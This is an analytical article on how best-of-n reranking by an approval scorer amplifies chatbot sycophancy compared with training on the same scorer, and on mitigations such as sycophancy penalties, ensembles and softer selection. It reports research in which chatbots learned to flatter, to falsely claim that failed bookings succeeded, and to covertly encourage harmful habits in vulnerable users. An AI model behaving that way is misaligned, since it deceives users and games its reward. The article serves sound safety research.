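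Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a chatbot that says only true things but picks the one that most supports the user's current view. In each round, the user states a belief about a yes/no question and the chatbot chooses between two facts. Each fact points towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time. The simulated user updates their belief perfectly rationally, but assumes the chatbot chose the fact at random.

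Even when the chatbot chose its facts this way in only a tenth of rounds, users became 99% confident of something false significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Users who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy were harder to mislead, but still vulnerable. Selected truths misled them more than fabrications did, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection is harder to detect.

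The simulation used two facts per round, but we can use its numbers to calculate the effect of larger batches. A single random fact supports a mistaken user's belief 40% of the time. If the chatbot picks the most agreeable of n random facts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6^n, which is 64% with two facts, 87% with four and over 99% with sixteen, even though every fact is true. Real users don't update their beliefs like the simulated ones, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how many people it would mislead.

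Combining approval with a leaky checker can be worse than using the leaky checker alone. Return to the checker that passes 10% of wrong drafts, and suppose that the wrong drafts it passes agree with the user and so get the highest approval scores. The chance of showing a correct answer is then

0.92^n − 0.72^n,

because the batch must contain no wrong draft that passes and at least one correct draft. It is 45% at n = 4, 26% at n = 16 and under 1% at n = 64. Choosing at random among the passing drafts would have kept accuracy near 71%. This is the worst case, but it is a good reason to break ties at random unless the checker is very reliable.

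Rewarding correctness doesn't necessarily remove flattery that the base model already has. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. During the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify, sycophancy rose by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points in five of six comparisons and fell by 1.1 points in the other. This was training, not reranking, and the verifiable tasks may seldom have included a user's opinion, so the result doesn't show that correctness rewards cause sycophancy. It does suggest that they are not an effective way to reduce it.

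### Reversing the user's opinion

A company can test whether its reranker selects for correctness or agreement by asking the same question with the user's stated opinion reversed. If the selected answer changes, the opinion has affected the result.

The test uses questions with known answers and three versions of each prompt. In the neutral version, the user gives no opinion. In the other two, the user leans towards either the correct answer or a particular wrong one. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses a convenient wording, in which the user names an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure".

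Engineers should first generate one batch of drafts from the neutral prompt, then score that batch with each version of the prompt. Because the drafts don't change, any change in the winning answer must come from the scorer. An answer key would select the same answer every time. If an approval scorer selects the right answer for the neutral prompt but the wrong one when the user leans toward it, the scorer has favored agreement over an answer it was able to rank first.

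The engineers should then draw fresh drafts for each version, because that is what users would receive. Drafts written for the neutral prompt rarely praise or endorse a particular user's view, so the first part of the test may give the scorer too few such drafts to select from. Fresh drafts also vary by chance, so the engineers need to run the neutral version twice to measure how often the answer changes when the prompt contains no opinion. If they repeat this at several values of n, the results at n = 1 show the base model's sycophancy, and any increase from there comes from the reranker.

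The experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Papadatos and Freedman compared feedback for users who liked and disliked a text. But both drew new drafts for each version of the prompt, so they couldn't fully separate a change in the drafts from a change in the scorer's preferences.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent models on moral questions, comparing each conversation with and without one added line of pushback. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, while others only challenged the model's answer. The models' ranking under one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. A reranker test that used only one kind of pushback could miss most of the sycophancy.

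The effects were also roughly 40 points larger when the model's own answers were split than when it always gave the same answer. This matters for best-of-n because a reranker can change the answer only if the batch contains different answers. Almost any reranker would look safe on a test of easy questions, so evaluations should report results by how divided the drafts are.

The test can work without an answer key. Yang and colleagues used 1,591 pairs of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One post in each pair tells the original story, and the other retells it from the other party's side. A chatbot counts as sycophantic if it absolves the narrator in both posts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that siding with both people requires inconsistent moral judgments. That is a little too strong, since sometimes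 nobody is to blame, but a reranker that absolved both sides more often as n rose would be hard to defend. For the soup plan, one version of the prompt could come from a founder eager to start and the other from a co-founder who wants to stop. The selected replies should give the same verdict on the plan, though they can differ in tone.

A scorer that always selects the same wrong answer passes the test, which is why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately. The test also misses flattery that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. If a chatbot told both the eager founder and the doubtful one that each bowl loses $2, it would pass even if it also called them equally brilliant.

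## Is reranking safer than training on the same scorer?

Reranking is usually safer than training on the same scorer when it chooses a single reply from a handful of drafts. It doesn't change the model's weights, it can only pick from what the base model already writes, and the company can switch it off. The advantage shrinks over a long conversation, because each selected reply influences the drafts that follow. It can disappear if the company trains its next model on the selected replies.

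### Undoing the damage

A reranker's effect is easy to isolate. A company that keeps the losing drafts can compare each winner with a random draft from the same batch and see what selection did to real conversations. To measure the effect of training, the company has to compare two models, which may differ in many other ways.

OpenAI had this problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

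Offline tests of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, the small number of people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no release test for sycophancy, launched the update. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

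OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Training can therefore be undone too, if the company has kept the old weights, but going back also discards whatever else the update improved, whereas switching off a reranker removes only the reranker.

A reranker would not necessarily have been easier to catch. Users who like a flattering model in an A/B test would presumably also like a flattering reranker. A company might also test the base model thoroughly, then add a reranker without repeating the tests, and so know little about the replies its users receive.

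### How much flattery is there to find?

The n-fold limit is the best argument for reranking. Selection can show a flattering reply only if the batch contains one, so if the model rarely flatters, even a badly biased scorer has few flattering replies to pick from. The table gives the highest possible share of selected replies that are flattering. Two of its rows use rates from *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which measured sycophantic replies in multi-turn medical conversations.

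| Share of drafts that flatter or give in | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.41% (GPT-OSS-120B, medical) | 1.6% | 6.4% | 23% |
| 5% (illustrative) | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 14.12% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, medical) | 46% | 91% | Over 99% |

The same reranker could therefore do almost no harm on one model and severe harm on another. This assumes the worst case, in which the scorer ranks every sycophantic draft above every non-sycophantic one.

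A low average can also hide prompts on which flattery is common. If 10% of drafts flatter on one prompt in a hundred and none do elsewhere, the average is 0.1%. Selecting the best of 16 drafts can then produce flattering winners up to 81% of the time on the affected prompts, but at most 0.8% of the time overall.

Real rates vary this much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they did not. An automatic classifier judged whole conversations, so these figures can't be used directly in the table, which needs rates for single drafts. They do suggest that an approval reranker would have the most sycophantic drafts to choose from in personal conversations,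 where users may also most want agreement.

The limit also means that a reranker can undo earlier training. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, which it trained on invented relationship scenarios, was half as sycophantic in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6, though it can't say how much of the drop that training caused. If another company cut the share of flattering drafts from 10% to 5%, an approval reranker with three candidates could raise the share of flattering answers to 14%, more than before the training. In tests of the base model, the company would see an improvement that its users don't get.

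The limit protects less against traits that come in degrees. Training may make a model stop endorsing bad business plans, but some drafts will still be warmer than others, and a scorer that favors warmth can select them. If the scorer responds only to warmth, and warmth follows a bell curve, the draft selected from 16 will on average be 1.77 standard deviations warmer than the mean. How much users notice depends on how widely the drafts vary, and if they all sounded alike, this kind of selection would have no effect.

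### How training makes rare replies common

Training can go further than reranking because it works in rounds. If one round makes a reply slightly more common, the model produces it more often in the next round, where it can be rewarded again.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation how much training on user feedback can worsen a chatbot's behavior. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama 3 chatbot that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both.

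Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users described an addiction and wanted encouragement to continue, the chatbot learned to give it. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and rated honest replies lower.

In the most worrying version, only 2% of the users in the therapy scenarios rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

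A reranker could target the same people if its scorer could see the conversation and had learned who likes encouragement. But it could only choose harmful replies that the original chatbot had written. If one draft in a thousand contained such encouragement, a reranker with 16 candidates could show it to at most 1.6% of those users. Training on the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations can make a behaviour up to 16 times as common in each round. If the model copied its training data perfectly, the behaviour's frequency could rise from 0.1% to 1.6%, then 26%, then 100% after three rounds.

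Williams and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the best conversations without using the worst as negative examples. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. Repeated selection was therefore enough to produce the behaviour. However, they selected across conversations with different users, not among several replies to the same message.

The study demonstrates that a behaviour almost absent at the start can become common if training keeps rewarding it. That finding applies beyond the experiment, but the rates are little guide to how often a commercial chatbot would behave this way, because the users were simulated, the conversations had only one or two chatbot turns, and the booking tool always failed.

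### One scorer, two methods

A fair comparison needs the same base model and the same scorer. In theory, training and reranking then have much in common. Developers often train a model to raise its average score while penalizing KL divergence from the base model. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result, in which training multiplies the frequency of each reply by

e^(βr),

then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reply's score, and β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the base model is weaker. Like best-of-n, this ideal form of training only changes how often the model gives replies it could already have written. Khalaf and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the two methods become equivalent in a limiting case.

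Training and best-of-n can still behave very differently, because training depends on the size of the score gaps between replies, while best-of-n depends only on their ranking. Suppose 0.1% of drafts flatter the user and the scorer mistakenly gives each of them 10 points more than any other draft. With β = 1, ideal training makes about 96% of replies flattering. Best-of-16 makes 1.6% flattering, and would do the same if the gap were only 0.01 points.

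Ignoring the gap can also make reranking worse. In the earlier example with rare superb corrections, best-of-4 picked an endorsement of the soup plan 85% of the time, and it would still do so if those corrections scored 10 instead of 2. With the corrections at 10, ideal training with β = 1 would endorse the plan less than 1% of the time. A reranker is therefore safer against rare replies that the scorer greatly overrates, but it benefits less from rare replies that deserve their high scores.

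Cost usually limits selection more than it limits training, because a company pays for a round of training once but pays for extra drafts on every message. If 0.1% of drafts are flattering and those drafts all score one point higher than the rest, best-of-16 has the same effect as ideal training with β = 2.8. Doubling β would raise flattery to about 21%, and a reranker would need 231 drafts per message to match that. The cost of extra drafts becomes a weaker protection as computation gets cheaper.

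Experiments comparing reranking and training on the same scorer have mainly measured overall quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which did not measure flattery, found over-optimization with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same learned scorers. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence for a similar change in quality, so KL divergence alone can't show which method is riskier.

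Shapira and colleagues come closer to comparing the two methods. Besides running best-of-n on a chatbot, they tested a version trained further with reinforcement learning, and it agreed with mistaken users more often than the original did. But they don't report whether that training used the same scorer as best-of-n, so the result fits the theory but doesn't show which method adds more sycophancy when the scorer is the same.

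### Selected replies as training data

Reranking is harder to separate from training when a company trains a model on the replies its reranker picked. This can easily happen by accident, because logs of past conversations contain only those replies. Developers also select replies for training on purpose. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build preference data is to sample several replies from one model and have a person, a reward model or a judge pick among them.

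Suppose a company serves the best of four drafts, trains its next model to reproduce the winners exactly, and then reranks that model's drafts with the same scorer. Each new draft is already the best of four, so the best of four new drafts is equivalent to the best of 16 old ones. After five rounds of selection, the result matches the best of 1,024. Flattery that began in 0.1% of drafts could reach 64% of replies, although the company never drew more than four drafts at a time. Switching off the reranker would no longer remove the bias, because most of it would be in the weights.

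Real training copies its data imperfectly and usually includes other material, which can make a large difference. In the same worst case, suppose that the reranker supplies only part of each round's data and that 0.1% of the rest is flattering. Flattery in the trained model eventually settles at about 46% if selected replies make up half of the data, but at about 0.4% if they make up a fifth. A small amount of flattery grows from round to round when the selected share exceeds roughly 1/n, so the more candidates a company draws, the smaller the share of selected replies it can safely train on.

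*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly training a model on those of its own outputs that people pick raises the average score by the pickers' standard, while the variation in scores collapses. The higher average is an improvement only if that standard is good.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the standard for selecting outputs changes over time. In its model, users pick one of K outputs, the next model trains on the picks, and users' tastes then drift towards what the new model produces. Without outside data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' tastes eventually replaces all the others. A larger K speeds this up. With enough outside data, the system settles on the same mixture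 wherever it started.

When users are moderately selective (τ = 1 in the paper's notation), Wei and colleagues' proof guarantees a stable mixture only if picked outputs make up less than about 1% of the training data. Staying below that limit is enough to guarantee stability, but much larger shares may be safe in practice. They tested the theory on small image generators and on GPT-2 writing news text, so the drift towards flattery in a chatbot remains a prediction.

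If users' tastes did drift this way, a company would have trouble noticing. A scorer retrained on recent ratings would predict the ratings of users who had grown used to flattery, and approval would rise along with the flattery.

### From one reply to a conversation

A selected reply also affects the next batch of drafts, long before anyone uses it for training, because the base model generates those drafts from a conversation that now includes the reply.

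Sycophancy tends to grow over a conversation even without a reranker. In *Why LLMs Give In*, 2.53% of single-turn replies were sycophantic, compared with 6.99% in multi-turn conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tests chatbots with five messages from a user who gradually adds pressure, flattery and new disclosures. Of the sycophantic failures the judge cited, 6% were in the first reply and 31% were in the fifth. The judge may have skipped milder early failures to quote the clearest one, which would exaggerate the trend. Still, a company that tests its reranker only on opening messages would probably miss much of the sycophancy.

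Models also seem to have difficulty departing from earlier replies in a conversation. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations begun by older ones, reading the old replies as their own. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction. But the results give reason to doubt that switching off a reranker mid-conversation would immediately restore the base model's usual behaviour.

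This carry-over weakens the n-fold limit. Suppose 5% of drafts flatter after an ordinary reply, and 20% do after a flattering one. Without a reranker, about 5.9% of replies in a long conversation flatter the user. If a reranker picks a flattering draft whenever there is one among four, the two rates rise to 19% and 59%, and about 31% of replies flatter the user. That is 5.3 times the original share, although choosing among four drafts can make flattery at most four times as common in any single turn. The overall increase is larger because each flattering reply also makes flattering drafts more likely in the next turn.

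The user's beliefs also change during a conversation. Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds and compared a chatbot that supported the user's current view with one that made random claims. When both interfered equally often, the supportive chatbot more often left users confident of something false. Random claims push a user in different directions, whereas supportive ones strengthen whichever belief has begun to form. An approval reranker could have the same effect if it selected for agreement at every turn.

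The closest experiment with real people selected replies for persuasiveness instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots tried to change the political opinions of adults in the UK. Before each reply, a reward model scored at least 12 drafts, and the chatbot sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. The persuasion conversations lasted seven turns on average.

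With open Llama models, reranking moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a version of GPT-4o. The models were evidently already producing persuasive drafts for the reranker to select. These drafts also contained more factual claims, so a test for open praise or agreement would not have detected the change.

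Training had a smaller effect than selection in this case. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be chance, and made the models' claims more accurate. The fine-tuning copied successful conversations rather than training against the reward model, so the result doesn't compare two uses of the same scorer. Still, it is a clear reason not to assume that selection always has the weaker effect.

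Reranking added much less, an average of 0.63 points, to models that large companies had already trained heavily, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which would leave less to choose between. If so, current chatbots may be better protected than the Llama models were. But newer models may also write more skilful persuasion, in which case even a small difference between drafts could matter.

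No published experiment appears to have used an approval scorer to rerank every turn of a conversation with a current model while measuring flattery and accuracy. None appears to have compared such a reranker with a model trained on the same scorer, either. A good test would match the reranker and the trained model on average score, run both for at least ten turns, and switch the reranker off partway through some conversations to see how long its influence lasts.

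## What weakens the amplification, and at what cost?

A company can keep its reranker and still subtract an unwanted trait, such as flattery, from the score, select less aggressively, or choose replies partly by a standard other than approval. Subtracting flattery helps whether the scorer overrates it or users really like it, as long as a detector can find it. Selecting less aggressively mainly helps when the scorer mispredicts approval. When users approve of replies that serve them badly, the company needs a standard other than approval to tell good replies from bad ones.

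### A penalty for sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a single-layer classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations and gives each reply a sycophancy score S. The reranker then picks the reply with the highest

R − λS,

where R is the original reward and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The researchers trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. Some were opinion questions, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. Training on these alone would have made the probe penalize all agreement, even with a user who says the earth is round, so they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative and labelled agreement there as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

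To set λ, they generated 32 comments on each poem in a set and measured how much R and S varied among comments on the same poem. They chose λ so that the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the reward, which gave the reward more influence on the choice.

The penalty worked up to n = 32, the largest batch tested. As n rose, the gap between comments on liked and disliked poems widened under UltraRM's plain reward but narrowed under its penalized reward. Starling-RM's plain reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

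However, the training examples included feedback on poems, with neutral comments labelled as non-sycophantic, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the winning comments became blander. Papadatos and Freedman showed that the penalty reduces sycophancy but left the trade-off between control and performance to future work.

As a rough illustration, suppose reward and flattery are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, and the probe measures flattery perfectly. Without a penalty, the draft selected from 16 is 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than an average draft. With a penalty weight of 0.75, it is 0.86 standard deviations less flattering than average, and selection keeps only 76% of its usual gain in reward. A weight of 0.2, equal to the correlation, would leave flattery at its average level and keep 98% of the gain. A penalty can therefore cancel the amplification with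 little loss of reward, but the loss is larger if it also makes replies much less flattering than the base model's.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. Their Theorem 6 applies to the ideal form of KL-regularized training, which multiplies each reply's frequency by e^(βr). Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among drafts that agree with a mistaken user, and m₀ its average among drafts that correct the user. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing reply divides those odds by e^(βλ), so the odds return to their original value when

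λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, agreement doesn't grow and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this penalty keeps the model closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training.

The formula was not derived for best-of-n, and it can fail completely there. In the earlier example, half of the drafts endorse the soup plan and score 1, while 5% of the corrections score 2 and the rest score 0. With β = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 0.72, which lowers the endorsements' score to 0.28. Ideal training would then leave endorsements at 50%. But because 0.28 is still between 0 and 2, the drafts' ranking doesn't change, and best-of-4 still picks an endorsement 85% of the time.

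A simple alternative to best-of-n is to pick one draft at random, note whether it agrees with the user, and return the highest-scoring draft that matches it in this respect. Agreement would then stay at the base model's rate for every n. The drawback is that if the random draft agreed with the user, the system could not return a correction, however good.

Both methods preserve whatever sycophancy the base model already has, and both need a detector that recognizes agreement and a way to tell that the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, and they warn that any practical detector will make mistakes that optimization can exploit. Suppose 20% of drafts endorse a mistake and the detector misses 5% of those. Undetected endorsements then make up 1% of drafts, but 47% of batches of 64 drafts contain at least one.

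### Repairing the scorer

The easiest repair is to change the scorer's prompt. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies. This requires no new training and adds only a few words to each scoring request. But the request can't help when the model can't identify the true reply, and on the 266 misconceptions the prompted model did only somewhat better than the plain one.

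*One Bias After Another* describes a fix that changes the reward model's activations. To find the direction associated with hedging, the researchers collected activations for pairs of answers such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They subtracted one group's average from the other's, then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed a score.

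The repair worked for hedging. Afterward, every model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The repair also worked for length in best-of-64 selection. On maths problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On open-ended requests, the repair improved the selected replies for four of the five reward models, as measured by a length-adjusted win rate.

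The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs. The direction that represents agreement in these models apparently also carries information that the scorer needs.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Papadatos and Freedman's success, because the two tests measured different things. A user who likes a poem is neither right nor wrong, so a test of feedback on poems can't show whether a penalty reduces agreement with users who are right. Their probe also read a middle layer of the reward model, while the repair altered the final one. For now, the evidence supports a sycophancy penalty more for feedback on creative work than for factual questions.

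### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with *One Bias After Another*, demonstrates this with a length penalty. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a reply. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

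| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened replies, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. One likely reason is that hedges take up words, so a model penalized for length drops them. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

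The experiment penalised length during training, so it doesn't show that a sycophancy penalty in a reranker would have similar side effects, but in principle it could. In the bell-curve example with a weight of 0.75, suppose another trait is unrelated to the reward but has a correlation of −0.3 with flattery. The penalty then favours that trait, and the winner of 16 drafts has 0.35 standard deviations more of it than an average draft, which is as large as the shift in flattery that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

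Length could be such a trait. The same paper examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on sycophancy would therefore tend to favour longer replies, and a penalty on length would tend to favour replies that endorse the poster.

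Tests of the scorer alone can miss all of this. The researchers re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, where a reranker makes its choices, the four newer models then favoured shorter replies, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. For one reward model, the accuracy of the selected maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

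The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The outcome depends on which replies the base model writes, so the same repaired scorer can succeed with one base model and fail with another. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved, though some of those repairs may still have worked. A developer should therefore test a repair by running best-of-n and measuring several traits of the winners, not just the one the repair targets.

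### Selecting less aggressively

Using fewer candidates needs no new model and saves money. In the first soup example, reducing n from 40 to 4 cuts the share of users who are told the plan is sound from 84% to 32%. But it also reduces the gain in everything else that approval tracks, such as clarity and relevance. Going from 64 candidates to 4 loses more than half of the average gain in score. Using fewer candidates can make sycophancy worse if the best corrections are rare.

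Soft best-of-n keeps the batch but chooses from it less strictly. It picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(sr), where r is the candidate's score and s sets how strict the choice is. At s = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as s grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With the original four replies to the soup plan, ordinary best-of-n would always show the gushing reply D. Soft best-of-n with s = 1 would show D 47% of the time, C 32%, the plain correction A 14% and the hedged correction B 7%.

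Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses n or s using one sample of replies with both the scorer's score and a measure of true quality. It converts the scores to quantiles and finds the point where stronger selection stops improving average quality. For best-of-n, a slight increase in n makes drafts above the quantile e^(−1/n) more likely to be selected and drafts below it less likely. This quantile is the 78th percentile with four candidates and the 98th with 64. The developer should stop increasing n when the drafts that become more likely are no longer better on average than the ones they replace.

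For example, suppose a draft at quantile u has quality u − u⁴⁹. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The winner's average quality is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 49),

which rises from 0.48 with one draft to 0.75 with seven, then falls to 0.42 with 64. HedgeTune would choose n = 7.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 replies to a prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned s gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n. In another experiment, they scored replies with small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences. Tuning recovered the peak quality when quality rose and then fell, and effectively switched selection off when the scorer was harmful from the start.

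HedgeTune relies on quality having at most one turning point as n changes, which isn't always true. It also sets one value of n for all prompts, although the best n for a maths question may be wrong for a question about a relationship.

Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that penalizes selection when it makes replies more than a chosen number of times as common as they are among the drafts. They prove that, with the right setting, its win rate doesn't fall as n grows. A company could then generate more drafts without automatically selecting more strongly, although it would still have to choose the setting.

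### Several scorers instead of one

Combining several scorers can help because when one overrates a reply by chance, the others may not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways, using the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, over-optimization still occurred with averaging. It did not occur with the other two methods, even with 12,500 candidates, and final quality, as scored by a larger reward model, was up to about 75% higher than with a single scorer.

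Ensembles do less to correct mistakes that all the scorers share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles in both training and reranking. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in later training, but neither kind removed every problem, because all the members made some of the same errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee for ensembles of unbiased scorers, but notes that scorers trained from the same base model may share flawed preferences.

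A formula shows how quickly shared errors limit the benefit. If J scorers have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five scorers with independent errors reduces the error variance by 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 40%, and no number of scorers can bring it above 50%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the formula behind these figures and prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every scorer rates flattering replies one point too high, the scorers agree with each other and give the same scores that perfect scorers would give if flattering replies really were one point better.

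Detecting an error that all the scorers share requires an outside measure of quality. That measure has its own errors, which look exactly like shared ones. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a judge that isn't part of the ensemble. For advice about relationships or business plans, even one good measure is difficult to find.

Running five scorers also costs more than running one, and the money may be better spent on a better scorer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles. The underlying model's size and initialization affected performance most.

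### Penalties for unfamiliar replies

A scorer is least reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on, and a large batch is more likely to contain such replies. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical replies from the base model. When the network predicts poorly for a reply, that reply is probably unusual, so the reranker lowers its score.

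The table shows accuracy at n = 512. The network was trained only on GSM8K's training problems, so the other two sets test whether the method works on new material.

| How the system selects | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Most familiar reply, ignoring the reward model | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

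The penalty helped on all three sets. But on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model altogether worked even better, so the penalty was partly offsetting harm caused by the reward model.

The method would do little against common kinds of flattery. If a fifth of the base model's drafts endorse the soup plan, the method would treat an endorsement as a familiar reply and not penalize it, but it might penalize an unusually good correction. Yu and colleagues tested the method only on questions with checkable answers, so its effect on flattery is unknown.

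### Why a better prediction of approval may not help

Ensembles and familiarity penalties are meant to make the scorer's predictions more reliable, which makes the problem worse if users like flattering replies that serve them badly. In the earlier bell-curve example where the flattery came entirely from users' taste, averaging five scorers with independent errors would raise the shift in flattery from 0.37 to 0.48 standard deviations. Taking the lowest of the five scores wouldn't help either, since all five would correctly predict that users like a flattering reply.

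A smaller n or a softer choice reduces this kind of flattery, but only by weakening selection for every trait that users like, good or bad. Approval also gives the company no reason to stop raising n, because it keeps rising with n. HedgeTune can help if true quality is measured by the benefit to the user, for example through an expert's assessment of the advice. If it is measured with more approval data, HedgeTune will select the n that produces the responses users like best.

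### Approval as a second filter

A company can also require replies to meet a standard of correctness or helpfulness before approval is considered. No published experiment appears to have tested this design with an approval scorer in a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' ideal scorer, which always scored truthful replies higher and selected far fewer sycophantic replies than the Claude 2 reward model did. This shows how much a perfect first filter could reduce sycophancy, but real filters make mistakes.

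Suppose the system draws 16 candidates, keeps the four that score highest for helpfulness, and shows whichever of the four has the highest approval score. The table compares this with two alternatives, assuming the two scores are unrelated and follow bell curves. Flattery has a correlation of 0.2 with approval and none with helpfulness. All figures are in standard deviations above an average candidate.

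| How the system selects | Helpfulness | Approval | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 0 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| Sum of the two scores | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Four most helpful, then approval | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.21 |

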